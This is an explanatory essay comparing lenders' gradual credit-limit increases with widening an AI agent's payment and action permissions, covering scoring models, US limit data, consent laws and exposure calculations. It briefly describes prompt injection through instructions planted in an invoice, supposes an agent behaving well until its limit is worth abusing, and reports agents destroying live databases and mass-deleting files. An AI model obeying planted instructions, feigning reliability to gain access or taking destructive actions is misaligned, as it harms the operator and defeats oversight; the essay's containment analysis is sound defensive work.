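# Raising an AI agent's permissions as lenders raise credit limits

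## Credit limits and agent permissions: the basic terms

A credit limit is the most that a cardholder may owe a lender at one time. Lenders that issue cards to risky customers often start them on a small limit and raise it as they repay, a practice called low and grow. Companies face a similar choice with AI agents, which are AI models given tools and instructions so they can act, for example by paying a bill, sending an email or deleting a record. The more an agent may do without asking, the more work it saves and the more damage it can cause. A company might therefore start an agent on narrow permissions and widen them as good results accumulate. Whether that is wise depends on what lenders gain by raising limits gradually, and on how much of that a company would gain with an agent.

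### What lenders mean by a limit, a default and a score

*Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes a credit limit as the amount a bank is willing to risk on one customer, given that customer's finances. Someone with a $1,000 limit who owes $300 can still spend $700. Lenders call this unused amount the open-to-buy, and they have to treat it as a possible liability because the customer can draw on it at any time. Repaying the debt restores it. Banks raise the limit for customers who have shown that they can carry more debt, lower it for customers whose finances are getting worse, and sometimes freeze it at the current balance when a borrower is in difficulty.

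Default usually means failure to repay. Lenders need a more precise definition because a payment that is four days late looks the same as one that will never come. Under the UK's banking rules on *Capital Requirements*, a borrower is in default if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without seizing security, or if a material debt is more than 90 days past due. Card lenders use a similar cutoff in their statistical models, usually 60 or 90 days according to the OCC. The exact day is somewhat arbitrary, but having a fixed cutoff matters because it lets two people looking at the same account agree on whether it has defaulted.

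A behavioral score is a lender's estimate of the chance that an existing customer will default, based on how the customer uses and repays an account. The score that a bank computes when somebody first applies is based on the application form and credit-bureau data. Thomas, Ho and Scherer explain in *Time will tell* how a behavioral score is built. Analysts pick a past date and a sample of customers. They gather measures from the 6 to 12 months before that date, such as average and maximum balances, missed payments, cash advances and the number of times the customer went over the limit. They then label each customer good or bad based on the customer's status 12 months after the date, with bad commonly meaning 90 days overdue. They may leave customers between 30 and 90 days late out of both groups to sharpen the contrast. A statistical method finds the weights on the measures that best separate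 good customers from bad, and the bank applies those weights to its current customers.

A credit score is only one input to a credit limit. Thomas and colleagues give an example in which a bank sets overdrafts from a grid of scores and account balances. A customer with a score above 500 and a balance over £2,500 gets a £15,000 overdraft, and one with a score below 300 and a balance under £500 gets none. Bank staff choose the amounts in the grid by judgment. Building a scorecard typically takes two years of history, so the weights describe customers as they were two or three years ago, and the bank has to assume that people still behave that way. The OCC warns that scores become less effective at separating good accounts from bad as consumers, the economy and the products change.

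### An agent with access to money

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as software systems, containing one or more AI models, that operate in some environment and take actions within it. Tools are the software through which an agent acts. A calculator is a tool, and so is a connection to a company's bank. Feng and colleagues separate what an agent is able to do from how far its designers let it proceed without a person. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one may have to ask before every step. An agent's freedom is thus a decision that somebody makes. Here that somebody is the operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent and grants its permissions. (Feng and colleagues use the word differently, for a user who directs the work at every stage.)

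An agent's permission limit is the most it may do without a human's approval. The limit includes an amount of money, but also which accounts the agent can reach and which kinds of action it can take.

AI agents that make payments are already on sale. Ramp (2026), a payments company, describes agents that pay on a customer's behalf within rules about approved vendors, payment methods and spending limits. Unlike ordinary autopay, which sends a fixed sum on a fixed day, such an agent can decide whether and what to pay. Ramp distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each payment before it goes out, from a human "on the loop", who sets the policy and watches. The research firm Forrester reports in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that, in some uses, AI now handles accounts payable (the work of paying a firm's bills) from start to finish with little human help. However,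 when Ramp (2026) first released its invoice agent, the agent filled in 85% of accounting fields correctly, with staff reviewing the bills. A mislabeled field is much less serious than a payment to the wrong firm, and the 85% figure does not measure how often an agent makes wrong payments.

In a made-up but ordinary case, a company lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent makes about 300 payments a month of up to $100 each and cannot pay out more than $2,000 a day. Larger invoices, some for $50,000, go to a human. The agent's mistakes come to light after about ten working days, for instance when a supplier complains or an accountant reconciles the books.

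With 21 working days in a month, 300 payments come to about 14 a day, or at most about $1,400. The daily cap leaves room for 20 full-sized payments on a busy day. A single $50,000 invoice is more than the agent could pay out in a month, even if it hit its cap every working day. Because of the delay, there are roughly 140 recent payments at any given time that nobody can yet call good or bad.

The agent might pay the same invoice twice, pay the wrong supplier, or pay a forged bill. It might also obey a false instruction that a fraudster planted in an invoice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the general form of this last danger, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials. The resulting payment looks properly authorized to the bank.

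### Matching the parts

The correspondence between lending and agent permissions is easy to set out.

| In lending | For an AI agent | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Operator | The company that owes the invoices |
| Borrower | AI agent | The invoice agent |
| Credit limit | Permission limit | $100 a payment, $2,000 a day |
| Default | Harmful action | Paying a forged, duplicate or misdirected invoice |
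| Repayment history | Track record: the checked history of what the agent did and how it turned out | Past payments old enough for errors to have surfaced |
| Raising or cutting the limit | Promotion or demotion | Letting the agent pay larger invoices, or fewer |

The comparison is also loose in several places, first because an agent repays nothing. A borrower is supposed to return the lender's money, but the invoice agent spends its operator's money for good, even when all goes well. A credit limit caps the running total, since a cardholder who reaches it can't borrow more until they pay off some of the debt. The agent's $2,000 cap resets every morning, so the company's possible loss depends on both the cap and the number of days before someone steps in. An agent's exposure is the most that the company could lose before someone notices and stops the agent. No single setting in the payment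 software shows this amount.

Repayment also lets lenders test borrowers with little effort, because each month the borrower either pays by the due date or doesn't. An invoice agent has no equivalent test. Someone has to discover that a payment was wrong, and an unchecked bad payment looks the same in the record as a good one. An operator who wants a reliable track record has to put resources into checking the agent's payments.

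A card issuer can pursue a borrower who defaults, send the debt to collectors, and report the default to the credit bureaus. An agent owns nothing that can be seized, so the company bears any loss the invoice agent causes unless it can recover the money from a supplier, an insurer or the firm that sold the agent.

A lender can tie a credit history to one named person, but it is less clear who the "borrower" is when a company keeps a record on an AI agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that even a "single" agent today is often several running copies built on more than one model. The company in the example could run ten copies of its invoice agent, or its vendor could replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name. In either case, it isn't obvious that the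 company could learn much about the new arrangement from the old record.

Finally, a dollar limit captures less of the risk for an agent than for a credit card. If the agent may also edit suppliers' bank details, it can change an account number without spending anything that day, but the change can send every later payment to a thief. Some of those payments may be irreversible actions, meaning actions that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost close to the harm itself. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks need stricter controls than reversible ones. Their examples of irreversible tasks include executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the firm. For some actions, an operator may want a ceiling, which is a limit that no track record can raise.

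### Three things a growing limit does

Starting with a small credit limit and raising it after good conduct helps a lender in three ways. It caps the loss if the customer turns out badly (containment), shows the lender which customers are reliable (information), and rewards good conduct with the prospect of more credit (incentive). There is little reason to distinguish these benefits on a credit card, which provides all three together, but the distinction matters for agents because the benefits require different things of the borrower. Containment requires nothing, since a $500 limit holds even a thief to about $500. Information requires that past conduct predict future conduct. Incentive requires a borrower who wants more credit and will change its behavior to get it. The central question about raising an agent's permissions this way is which of the three benefits carry over.

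Containment has the best prospects because it does not depend on what the agent is like. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which agents with little standing face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with few interruptions. They present a design, not trial results, but ordinary payment software can enforce the cap, provided it is kept where the agent cannot change it. Limits can loosen in practice. The OCC notes that a bank may let its most creditworthy customers exceed their limits by 20 or 30 percent, and it advises banks to track such approvals as exceptions. An operator who approves a single $400 invoice above an agent's cap is making the same kind of exception. Every promotion also weakens containment by raising the amount at stake, so the case for promoting an agent has to come from one of the other two functions.

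Lenders learn a lot from an open account. When a stranger applies for a card, the bank has a credit score, a credit report and whatever income the applicant claims. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) describes how, once the customer starts using the card, the bank sees spending and payment behavior directly and can adjust the limit to fit. A small limit therefore lets the bank learn about a customer while risking little money. The invoice agent makes about 300 payments a month, so it produces evidence far faster than a cardholder who makes one repayment a month.

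That evidence may not extend to larger tasks. An agent that has paid many $100 invoices without error may still mishandle a $50,000 invoice, which may come with staged payments, a disputed delivery or a contract of a kind the agent has never had to read. Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that agents often cause harm through incompetence at a new or complex task, particularly one outside their training data. Card lenders face a milder version of this problem, since a person who repays $500 may not manage $5,000, but the task stays the same and only the amount changes.

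Researchers disagree about whether incentives would work on agents as they do on borrowers. A cardholder who expects to need a larger limit next year has a reason to pay on time this year. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar in markets where agents compete for work, because a damaged reputation would reduce an agent's future earnings and so give it strong reasons to be reliable. Kolt doubts that rewards designed for people will work on software, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Designers could perhaps make an agent care about money, but Kolt warns that an agent looking after its own finances would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem rewards are meant to solve. And if an agent fails because it lacks skill, promising it broader permissions won't help it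 read an unfamiliar invoice.

Arbel and colleagues argue instead that agents already pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious, and that nearly any goal needs resources such as money and computing power. They propose a new legal entity, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and lose it in court, which would give the agents a reason to behave. The argument is coherent, but it requires new law and agents with lasting goals, and the invoice example has neither. The invoice agent earns and keeps nothing, so a higher limit doesn't reward it unless training has made it want wider access. If it does want wider access, it could behave well only until the limit is high enough to be worth abusing. Card lenders face a similar problem in bust-out fraud, where a customer deliberately builds a good payment record and then uses all the available credit with no intent to repay.

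Whether or not the agent responds to incentives, the people around it do. Its vendor gains if customers trust the agent with bigger invoices, and will probably test updates more carefully if it expects to lose those customers after a bad month. This works only if someone can trace a bad payment back to the vendor. Arbel and colleagues call tracing an AI's action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and they warn that makers and users of agents will generally prefer this to be hard because they risk liability.

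## How lenders raise limits and what followed

A lender that has a behavioral score for a customer must decide how much credit the score justifies and when to offer more. Card companies long used simple rules for this, and some later used models to find the most profitable sequence of limits over a customer's lifetime. Data on US credit cards show how limits changed, and a few experiments show how borrowers respond.

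### From a score to a limit

The weights in a behavioral score usually come from logistic regression, according to So's *Optimizing credit limit policy by Markov Decision Process Models*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton. In this method, the weighted sum of the measures equals the logarithm of the odds against default:

score = log((1 − PD) / PD)

PD is the probability of default, usually over the next 12 months. A score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the customer will not default, or a 4.7% chance of default. At a score of 5, the chance is 0.7%. Banks often convert these scores to a more convenient scale. At the UK bank in So's study, scores ranged from 200 to 780.

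Card companies commonly turned scores into limits with decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. *Method and system for enhancing credit line management* (Google Patents, 2004), a patent application for a newer approach, gives an example. A customer with a $2,000 limit and a $1,500 balance gets another $1,000 of credit if their risk score is 650, and $750 if it is between 600 and 650. The inventors object that such rules use the customer's behavior on the current limit and cannot predict behavior on a larger one.

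### Choosing limits several months ahead

A higher limit may change how much a customer borrows next month, which affects the customer's score and therefore the best limit after that. *Modelling the profitability of credit cards by Markov decision processes* (So and Thomas, 2011) accounts for this with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when chance also affects what happens next.

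The model sorts customers into states. A state consists of a credit limit band, *l*, and a behavioral score band, *i*. Each month the lender can keep the limit or raise it to a new level, *l′*. (In So's version it cannot lower the limit, because many lenders follow that policy.) The model also needs the monthly profit from a customer in each state, *r(l, i)*, and the transition probability *p(i′ | l, i)*, which is the chance that the customer will be in score band *i′* next month. The value of a customer is then

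*V(l, i)* = the maximum, over all *l′* ≥ *l*, of [ *r(l, i)* + λ × Σ *p(i′ | l, i)* × *V(l′, i′)* ]

In words, a customer is worth this month's profit plus the average value of wherever the customer might be next month, assuming the lender always picks the best limit. The sum covers all the score bands the customer could move to. The discount factor λ is slightly below 1 because money earned later is worth less. A computer can start with rough values and recalculate them until they stop changing. This took less than ten seconds with So's data.

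A made-up example with two states, paying and defaulted, shows how the equation works. A customer with a £500 limit brings in £6 a month and has a 0.3% chance of defaulting each month, in which case the bank loses £500. Let λ be 0.99. If the limit never changes, the value *V* of a paying customer must satisfy *V* = 6 + 0.99 × (0.997*V* − 0.003 × 500), which gives about £348. The bank is considering a £2,000 limit, with which the customer would bring in £15 a month.

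| | £500 limit | £2,000 limit, same default risk | £2,000 limit, double the default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit while paying | £6 | £15 | £15 |
| Monthly chance of default | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Loss on default | £500 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Value of a paying customer | £348 | £699 | £196 |

The bank should raise the limit if the monthly default risk stays at 0.3%, but not if it doubles. The decision changes at about 0.5%, so the bank needs a quite precise estimate of a small probability, at a limit this customer has never had.

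So's study used data on 50,797 accounts at a UK bank from 2001 to 2004. It grouped the accounts into eight bands by credit limit and four ordinary bands by score, with a separate band for high-risk customers. The model recommended moving nearly every customer in the four ordinary bands to the top limit, above £5,500, including most of those whose limits were below £500. According to So, many of these customers would be unable to repay, and lenders should not use the policy without adjustment.

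According to So, the recommendation came from the low default probabilities in the data. Those probabilities were probably too low for the customers in question, because the bank had already decided who could have a limit above £5,500. The low default rate in that group partly reflects this selection, but the model applies it to anyone whose limit jumps there from £500. A company would make the same mistake if it assumed that an agent with experience of only $100 invoices would have the same error rate as agents it already trusts with $50,000 invoices.

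Small samples cause a separate problem. *Optimizing credit limit policies to maximize customer lifetime value* (So and Thomas, 2007) gives an example in which nine of 8,500 customers with a £5,000 limit default, and none of the 500 customers with a limit of £2,000 to £3,000 do. A model fitted directly to these numbers would assign the lower limit a default risk of zero. But if the 500 customers had the same risks as the larger group, there would still be about a 43% chance that none of them defaulted.

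So's remedy was to replace very low observed default rates with cautious estimates. For customers with the best scores and the lowest limit, for example, a monthly rate of zero became 0.015%. In a test on the bank's Mastercard accounts, this lowered most of the estimated customer values by about 1% and changed none of the recommended limits. The cautious estimates allowed for small samples but did not correct for the way the bank had chosen its high-limit customers.

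The word "Markov" refers to another simplification, that the next state depends only on the present one. The model therefore gives two customers with the same score and limit the same prospects, even if one has been improving for a year and the other getting worse. Tests by So rejected this assumption by a wide margin. Adding the previous month's state improved the fit, but the tests rejected that version too. But So kept the simpler model because a longer memory multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer customers in each.

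Bank One, a US bank, used the same general method in a system called PORTICO ("portfolio control and optimization"). *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (Trench, Pederson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the system chose each cardholder's credit limit and interest rate using past purchases, payments, profitability and risk of late payment. The bank tested PORTICO against its existing method for more than a year, and PORTICO did better. The authors estimated that it might add over $75 million a year to profits. That figure is a projection, and five of the six authors worked at Bank One, but the trial is still stronger evidence than So's calculation because the bank compared the two methods directly instead of relying on a model's predictions of its own performance.

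Card companies also experiment with limits. Bord and colleagues describe large trials in which lenders occasionally depart from their usual policy to see whether another one earns more. These trials resemble reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions through trial and reward. Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), however, say in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* that banks have so far made only limited use of that technique. A card company can tolerate mistakes in these trials because it spreads them over thousands of small accounts, but a company with one invoice agent can't spread its mistakes this way.

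### What happened to limits in the United States

The best evidence on low and grow comes from Bord and colleagues, who used monthly reports that 26 large banks filed with the Federal Reserve from 2014 to 2024. The reports cover more than 70% of US credit card balances, and the researchers' sample of one account in 200 contains over 150 million monthly observations. Unlike credit-bureau data, the reports show whether the bank or the customer initiated each change in a limit.

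Subprime borrowers, meaning those with low credit scores, had an average limit of about $700 on a new card. The average was $2,700 five years after opening and almost $5,000 after eight years. Borrowers with the highest scores started above $12,000 and reached about $15,000 after five years. Lenders thus use low and grow mainly for risky customers.

The rise from $700 to $2,700 overstates how much a typical customer's limit grew. The $700 average includes cards that the customer or bank later closed, or that the bank charged off, meaning it wrote off the debt as a loss. Those cards drop out of the later averages. Among subprime cards still open at the end of 2024, Bord and colleagues found that the average limit started at $1,300 and rose to $2,300 after five years and $3,200 after eight. The five-year increase was 75%, compared with 285% in the uncorrected figures.

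Survivorship bias can raise the average credit limit even when no borrower receives an increase. Suppose a bank opens five cards with $400 limits and five with $1,000 limits, for an average of $700. If the five smaller accounts close, the average becomes $1,000. Similarly, a company might try 20 invoice agents and shut down eight that made bad payments. The other 12 would have an excellent average record, whether or not any of them had improved. To learn how often an agent with a good start later fails, the company has to keep the eight failures in its figures.

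Improving credit scores account for another part of the increase. Among borrowers whose scores stayed subprime, the average limit was only $1,600 after five years.

Lenders often give the first increase early. About 55% of subprime accounts receive at least one within six months of opening, compared with about 25% of accounts in the two highest score groups. Six monthly payments are weak evidence about one person, and a customer who stops paying in the fourth month has barely had time to become 90 days late by the sixth. Lenders can act this early because they have watched many similar accounts over longer periods, but the operator of a new kind of agent has no such history.

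Banks raise credit limits far more often than they cut them. In a typical quarter, they raise the limits on about 4% of cards and lower them on about 0.5%. Over a year, more than 12% of cards get an increase. In the eleven years studied, cuts outnumbered increases only in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic led banks to stop most increases. In recent years, banks themselves have initiated 75 to 80% of increases. In a February 2026 update, Bord and colleagues estimate that increases provide about a third of all new available credit.

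### Why lenders favor customers who carry debt

A customer who carries part of the balance into the next month pays interest on it. Lenders call these customers revolvers, and they call customers who pay in full transactors. Bord and colleagues found that limit increases initiated by banks were 1.5 to 2 times as common among revolvers as among transactors, while increases requested by customers were about equally common in both groups.

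The chance of a limit increase rises with carried debt until the debt reaches 40 to 50% of the limit, and then falls. Customers whose carried debt exceeds 90% of the limit are no more likely to get an increase than those who carry none. Carrying debt worth 20 to 30% of the limit raises the chance about as much as a 66-point improvement in credit score.

The reason is profit. Interest makes up the great majority of what lenders earn from cards, so a careful customer who never pays any is worth less to them. So's estimates for the UK bank show the pattern clearly. Among customers with the highest limits, those with the best scores brought in about £15 a month, those in the lowest ordinary score band £64, and those in the high-risk band £110. A default cost £5,722, which is about 90 months of profit at £64. Lenders therefore want customers who borrow a lot and stay some distance from default.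 (So had no profit records and took monthly profit to be 2% of the balance, so the amounts are approximate.)

Customers borrow more after an increase. Bord and colleagues followed accounts for a year before and after. Carried debt fell at once as a share of the limit, because the limit was larger, but the share returned to its old level within eight months of an increase by the bank. On an average account, carried debt rose by about 40%, which used about 30% of the new credit. The pattern was similar for customers who had been using little of their limit, so a shortage of credit doesn't explain it. Self-control problems might, and the researchers build that explanation into their model of who gains and who loses from increases.

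A high credit limit is partly a sign that the bank expects to earn money from the customer. An AI agent's vendor may be in a similar position, since it also gains from wider permissions. Its advice to widen them deserves some suspicion, even when the agent's record is good.

### Laws on increases the customer did not request

US law requires little of a bank that raises a limit on its own initiative. The bank must consider whether the customer can afford the payments, but research that Bord and colleagues cite found that this requirement rarely constrains lenders. A bank must give reasons when it lowers a limit or refuses a request to raise one, but not when it raises one unasked.

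Other countries are stricter. The United Kingdom prohibits increases for customers who have been in persistent debt for at least 12 months, meaning they have paid more in interest and fees than toward the debt itself. Since 2018, Australia has prohibited banks from initiating or suggesting any increase, although customers can still ask for one. Canadian banks need the customer's consent for each increase and must confirm spoken consent in writing by the next statement. Singapore and New Zealand have similar consent rules.

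The European Union now requires consent as well. Article 17 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) tells member states to prohibit granting credit to consumers "without their prior request and explicit agreement." Bord and colleagues interpret this as covering increases in credit limits. Member states had until November 20, 2025 to write the directive into national law, and it was to apply from November 20, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits*. The rules took effect that day, Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*, citing the European Commission.

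European cardholders did not necessarily all gain the protection on the same day. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains that a directive sets a result and leaves each country to decide how to achieve it. Spain had missed the deadline for changing its law, and in early October 2026 the Commission gave it two more months, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

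Bord and colleagues compared the two approaches in their model. A version of the British-style rule that bars increases for anyone carrying debt improved average well-being by as much as a 1.1% rise in consumption would. A consent rule did about as well if customers understood their self-control problems, and worse if they didn't, because those customers accept increases that harm them. The results depend on assuming that many cardholders have such problems. In a model without them, nearly all additional credit would count as a benefit.

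A consent rule would be simple to apply to agents. A vendor's software update could not widen an agent's permission limit until the operator agreed. As with cardholders, the protection would depend on how well the operator understood the risk.

### Experiments on default and repayment

It is harder to find out whether higher limits cause defaults. Banks give increases to customers they expect to repay, so those customers might default less often than others even if the increases made them more likely to default. Customers who are about to default for other reasons may also borrow heavily just beforehand. So researchers need cases in which customers get more credit at random, or nearly so.

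Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018), in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*, compared borrowers just above and just below the credit-score cutoffs that banks use to set limits. If a bank gives noticeably higher limits to applicants who score at least 700, then applicants with 699 and 700 are almost identical apart from their limits. The researchers found 743 such jumps in data on 8.5 million US credit cards. Borrowers with the lowest scores increased their debt the most when given higher limits. Lending more to them also raised losses from default, which quickly reduced the bank's profit on the additional credit. The harm from a larger limit thus falls mostly among the customers that low and grow is meant for. However, the method compares limits that banks set when they opened the accounts, and a customer who has earned an increase through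 months of repayment may be a better risk.

Bord and colleagues report that in Deniz Aydin's (2022) field experiment on credit limits, total debt grew by about 18% of the additional credit. This confirms that larger limits cause borrowing. The rate in Bord and colleagues' own data was higher, at 30%, which may partly be because banks chose customers who were about to borrow anyway. More debt gives a customer more to default on, but the 18% figure doesn't measure how many customers later defaulted.

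In a separate experiment, Karlan and Zinman (2009, *Observing Unobservables*) tested whether people repay more reliably when good conduct earns them better credit later. A South African lender mailed about 58,000 loan offers to former customers. After borrowers had agreed to a loan, the lender told a randomly chosen group that they would get low interest rates on future loans if they stayed in good standing. Because the promise came as a surprise, it could not affect who took the loan, so any difference in repayment had to come from borrowers changing their behavior. The promise reduced defaults, and the researchers estimated from the experiment as a whole that perhaps 13 to 21% of defaults came from choices that borrowers would have made differently with better incentives.

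This is good evidence that the incentive behind low and grow can work on people, although the reward was cheaper credit rather than a larger limit. Incentives still don't explain most of the defaults. Some borrowers presumably could not pay, whatever they were promised about future loans.

The South African borrowers also knew what they had to do to earn the reward. Ordinary cardholders usually don't, because banks keep their rules for raising limits secret. Bord and colleagues assume in their model that increases surprise customers, and add that they needed considerable time and research to begin to understand how banks decide. A bank with secret rules can still learn from how its customers behave, but the customers have little reason to behave better. An operator who hopes the prospect of promotion will improve an agent's conduct would have to tell the agent, or at least its vendor, what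 earns a promotion.

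## Measuring what an agent could lose

Before a bank raises a credit limit, it estimates how much it would lose if the customer stopped paying. An operator needs a similar estimate before widening an agent's permissions. Most of the bank's method works for payments, but it works less well for actions that have no price and for permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

### The lender's formula

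The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the international body that sets standards for bank regulators, gives the formula as

EL = PD × EAD × LGD

EL is the expected loss, and PD is again the probability of default. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe when they default. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of that amount that the bank won't recover. If a customer has a 4% chance of default and would owe $1,000, and the bank would lose 75% of it, the expected loss is 0.04 × $1,000 × 0.75 = $30.

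It is tempting to use today's balance as the exposure, but customers can keep borrowing until they default. The Basel Committee therefore counts the balance plus likely future borrowing from the unused part of the limit. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009), in *EAD Calibration for Corporate Credit Lines*, write this as

EAD = balance + LEQ × unused credit

LEQ, or loan equivalent, is the share of the unused credit that a borrower draws before defaulting. The researchers estimated it from Spain's national credit register, using almost 700,000 credit lines to firms, of which 4,289 ended in default. Firms one year from default drew 48% of the credit they had left. Firms five years from default drew 76%, since they had longer to borrow. Three earlier US studies found averages between 39% and just over 60%.

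Suppose a firm has drawn half of a €60,000 credit line, the median size in the Spanish data, and will default in a year. By then it will, on average, have drawn 48% of the unused €30,000 and will owe €44,400. A bank that counted only the present balance would underestimate its exposure by about a third.

A good credit rating makes default less likely, but it doesn't reduce the exposure. In one of the US studies, based on Citibank's credit lines, the estimated LEQ was 69% for firms with the top rating and 44% for firms with a very poor one. Weak firms have usually used much of their credit already, so they have less left to draw than a strong firm that fails. Zhao, Dwyer and Zhang, in *Usage and exposures at default of corporate credit lines*, also found that US firms borrow more as default approaches.

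*Exposure at Default of Unsecured Credit Cards* (Qi, 2009) studied a large national sample of US card defaults and concluded that borrowers are "more active than lenders" in the "race to default." *Opportunistic Borrowing in the Credit Card Market* (Antoniou, Lyman and colleagues, 2025) studied about 7,000 UK cardholders who missed payments on several cards, and found that they did not max out their cards once they had fallen behind. On the cards that banks eventually wrote off, borrowers left about £721 unused, from an average limit of about £4,800. The two studies are compatible, because the UK borrowers did use their cards more in the months before they first missed a payment. The full limit is the worst case, and the average loss is somewhat smaller.

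The Basel formulas can rely on averages because they assume many small loans, so that unusually large and small losses cancel out. A company with one invoice agent can't average this way. The UK borrowers may also have held back from borrowing for reasons that would not apply to an agent. Antoniou and colleagues estimate that the borrowers acted as though each £1 of unpaid debt would cost them £2.17. A fraudster who controls an agent through instructions hidden in an invoice has no such reason to leave money unspent, so the company should count the agent's whole limit as the possible loss.

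### Exposure depends on time as well as money

Because an agent's daily cap resets every morning, its exposure is

exposure = the most it can pay in a day × the number of days until someone stops it

The invoice agent has a daily cap of $2,000 and the delay is ten working days, so the company's exposure is $20,000. Some settings change this amount much more than others.

| Change to the invoice agent | Exposure |
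|---|---|
| No change | $20,000 |
| Payment cap falls from $100 to $50 | $20,000 |
| Staff find errors in five working days | $10,000 |
| Agent can also pay on weekends | $28,000 |
| Both caps rise to $50,000, to allow one large invoice a day | $500,000 |

Halving the payment cap would not reduce the total the agent could lose, because it could make 40 smaller payments instead, but the cap does limit the cost of a single mistake. Weekends add to the possible loss because ten working days span 14 calendar days, and the daily cap resets on each one. The company could also add a cap of $14,000 over any ten working days, which would work more like a credit limit and still allow the agent's usual 140 payments, even if each were for $100.

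Ten days is only the typical delay. If some bad payments take 30 working days to surface, the exposure from those payments is $60,000. Running ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, would multiply any of these figures by ten.

The company can now apply the lender's formula, although it has to guess the probabilities. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the company recovers half the money. With 3,600 payments a year of $100 each, ordinary mistakes cost about $180 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a fraudster takes over the agent and spends the full $20,000, and that the company would recover a quarter of it. That adds an expected loss of $150 a year.

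The two averages are close, but the company pays the first in small amounts every year and the second as a single loss of $15,000. According to the Basel Committee, banks cover expected losses through pricing and money set aside, as a normal cost of business, and hold capital against rare losses that are much larger. A company can likewise accept $180 a year as the price of automation, but it should check that it could survive losing $15,000 at once. The company has little basis for the 1% figure, whereas it can work out the $20,000 from the agent's settings and the time it takes to find errors. This makes exposure the more reliable guide to setting a new agent's limit.

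### Actions that have no price

An agent with access to an account can cause losses larger than its dollar cap. If the invoice agent can edit a supplier's bank details, the exposure includes everything the company pays that supplier before someone notices the change, even a $50,000 invoice that a human approves.

A payment cap can also fail to limit what an agent commits to by contract. An agent with a $100 cap could sign a three-year software subscription at $90 a month, which commits the company to $3,240. The operator should count the full commitment, or the cost of getting out of it if that is lower.

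When an agent deletes data, the loss is the cost of restoring what can be recovered plus the value of what can't. Backups reduce the share that is lost, but not always to zero. The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the AI model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

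Deletions can also happen too fast for anyone to step in. An AI agent deleted three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, deleting those files would have taken 80 hours, long enough for a person to notice. Faster review would not have helped in either case without a limit on speed or a backup that the agent could not reach.

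Data sent outside the company is worse in one respect, because nobody can retrieve it. The operator may not know what a leaked customer list would cost, but it can count and cap the records the agent can read and the outside addresses the agent can send them to.

### Scoring actions or sorting them into tiers

An operator with dozens of such actions needs some way to compare them. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose a formula:

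risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is, irreversibility measures how hard the action is to undo, and scope measures how far the damage could spread. The formula uses the highest of the three scores as the risk, so a low score on one cannot offset a high score on another. The software then divides a trust score by the risk. It allows the action if the result is high enough, asks a human if it is lower, and blocks the action if it is lower still.

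Suppose the operator scores a $100 payment at 0.2 for confidentiality, 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.1 for scope, and an edit to a supplier's bank details at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Each action's risk is its highest score, so the payment has a risk of 0.4 and the edit 0.9. Dividing a trust score of 0.8 by these risks gives ratios of 2.0 for the payment and 0.89 for the edit. If an action needs a ratio of at least 1.2 to proceed and at least 1.0 to go to a human for review, the software makes the payment and blocks the edit. Averaging the three scores would have given the edit a risk of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.33, so the software would have allowed it.

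The formula can also limit how risky an action an agent can take without a human. Trust scores go no higher than 1, so with a threshold of 1.2, any action with a risk above about 0.83 always requires a human. Lowering the threshold to make the agent more convenient weakens that protection.

Trust in this scheme depends mostly on the current situation, such as where the agent's information came from and which tool it is about to use, and little on the agent's track record. An agent with a spotless record over the past year would still get a low score while reading an invoice from an unknown sender. A credit limit has no equivalent adjustment for the current situation, and adding one would be useful.

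The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. Shi and colleagues apply it to a phone with a built-in AI agent, whose rapid tapping on shopping and ticket apps reportedly led services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts in December 2025. They assign a trust score of 0.18 and a risk score of 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2. But they chose those scores after the incident, so the example shows how the formula works but doesn't test it. The formula also leaves out the amount of money involved, and it accounts for how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is.

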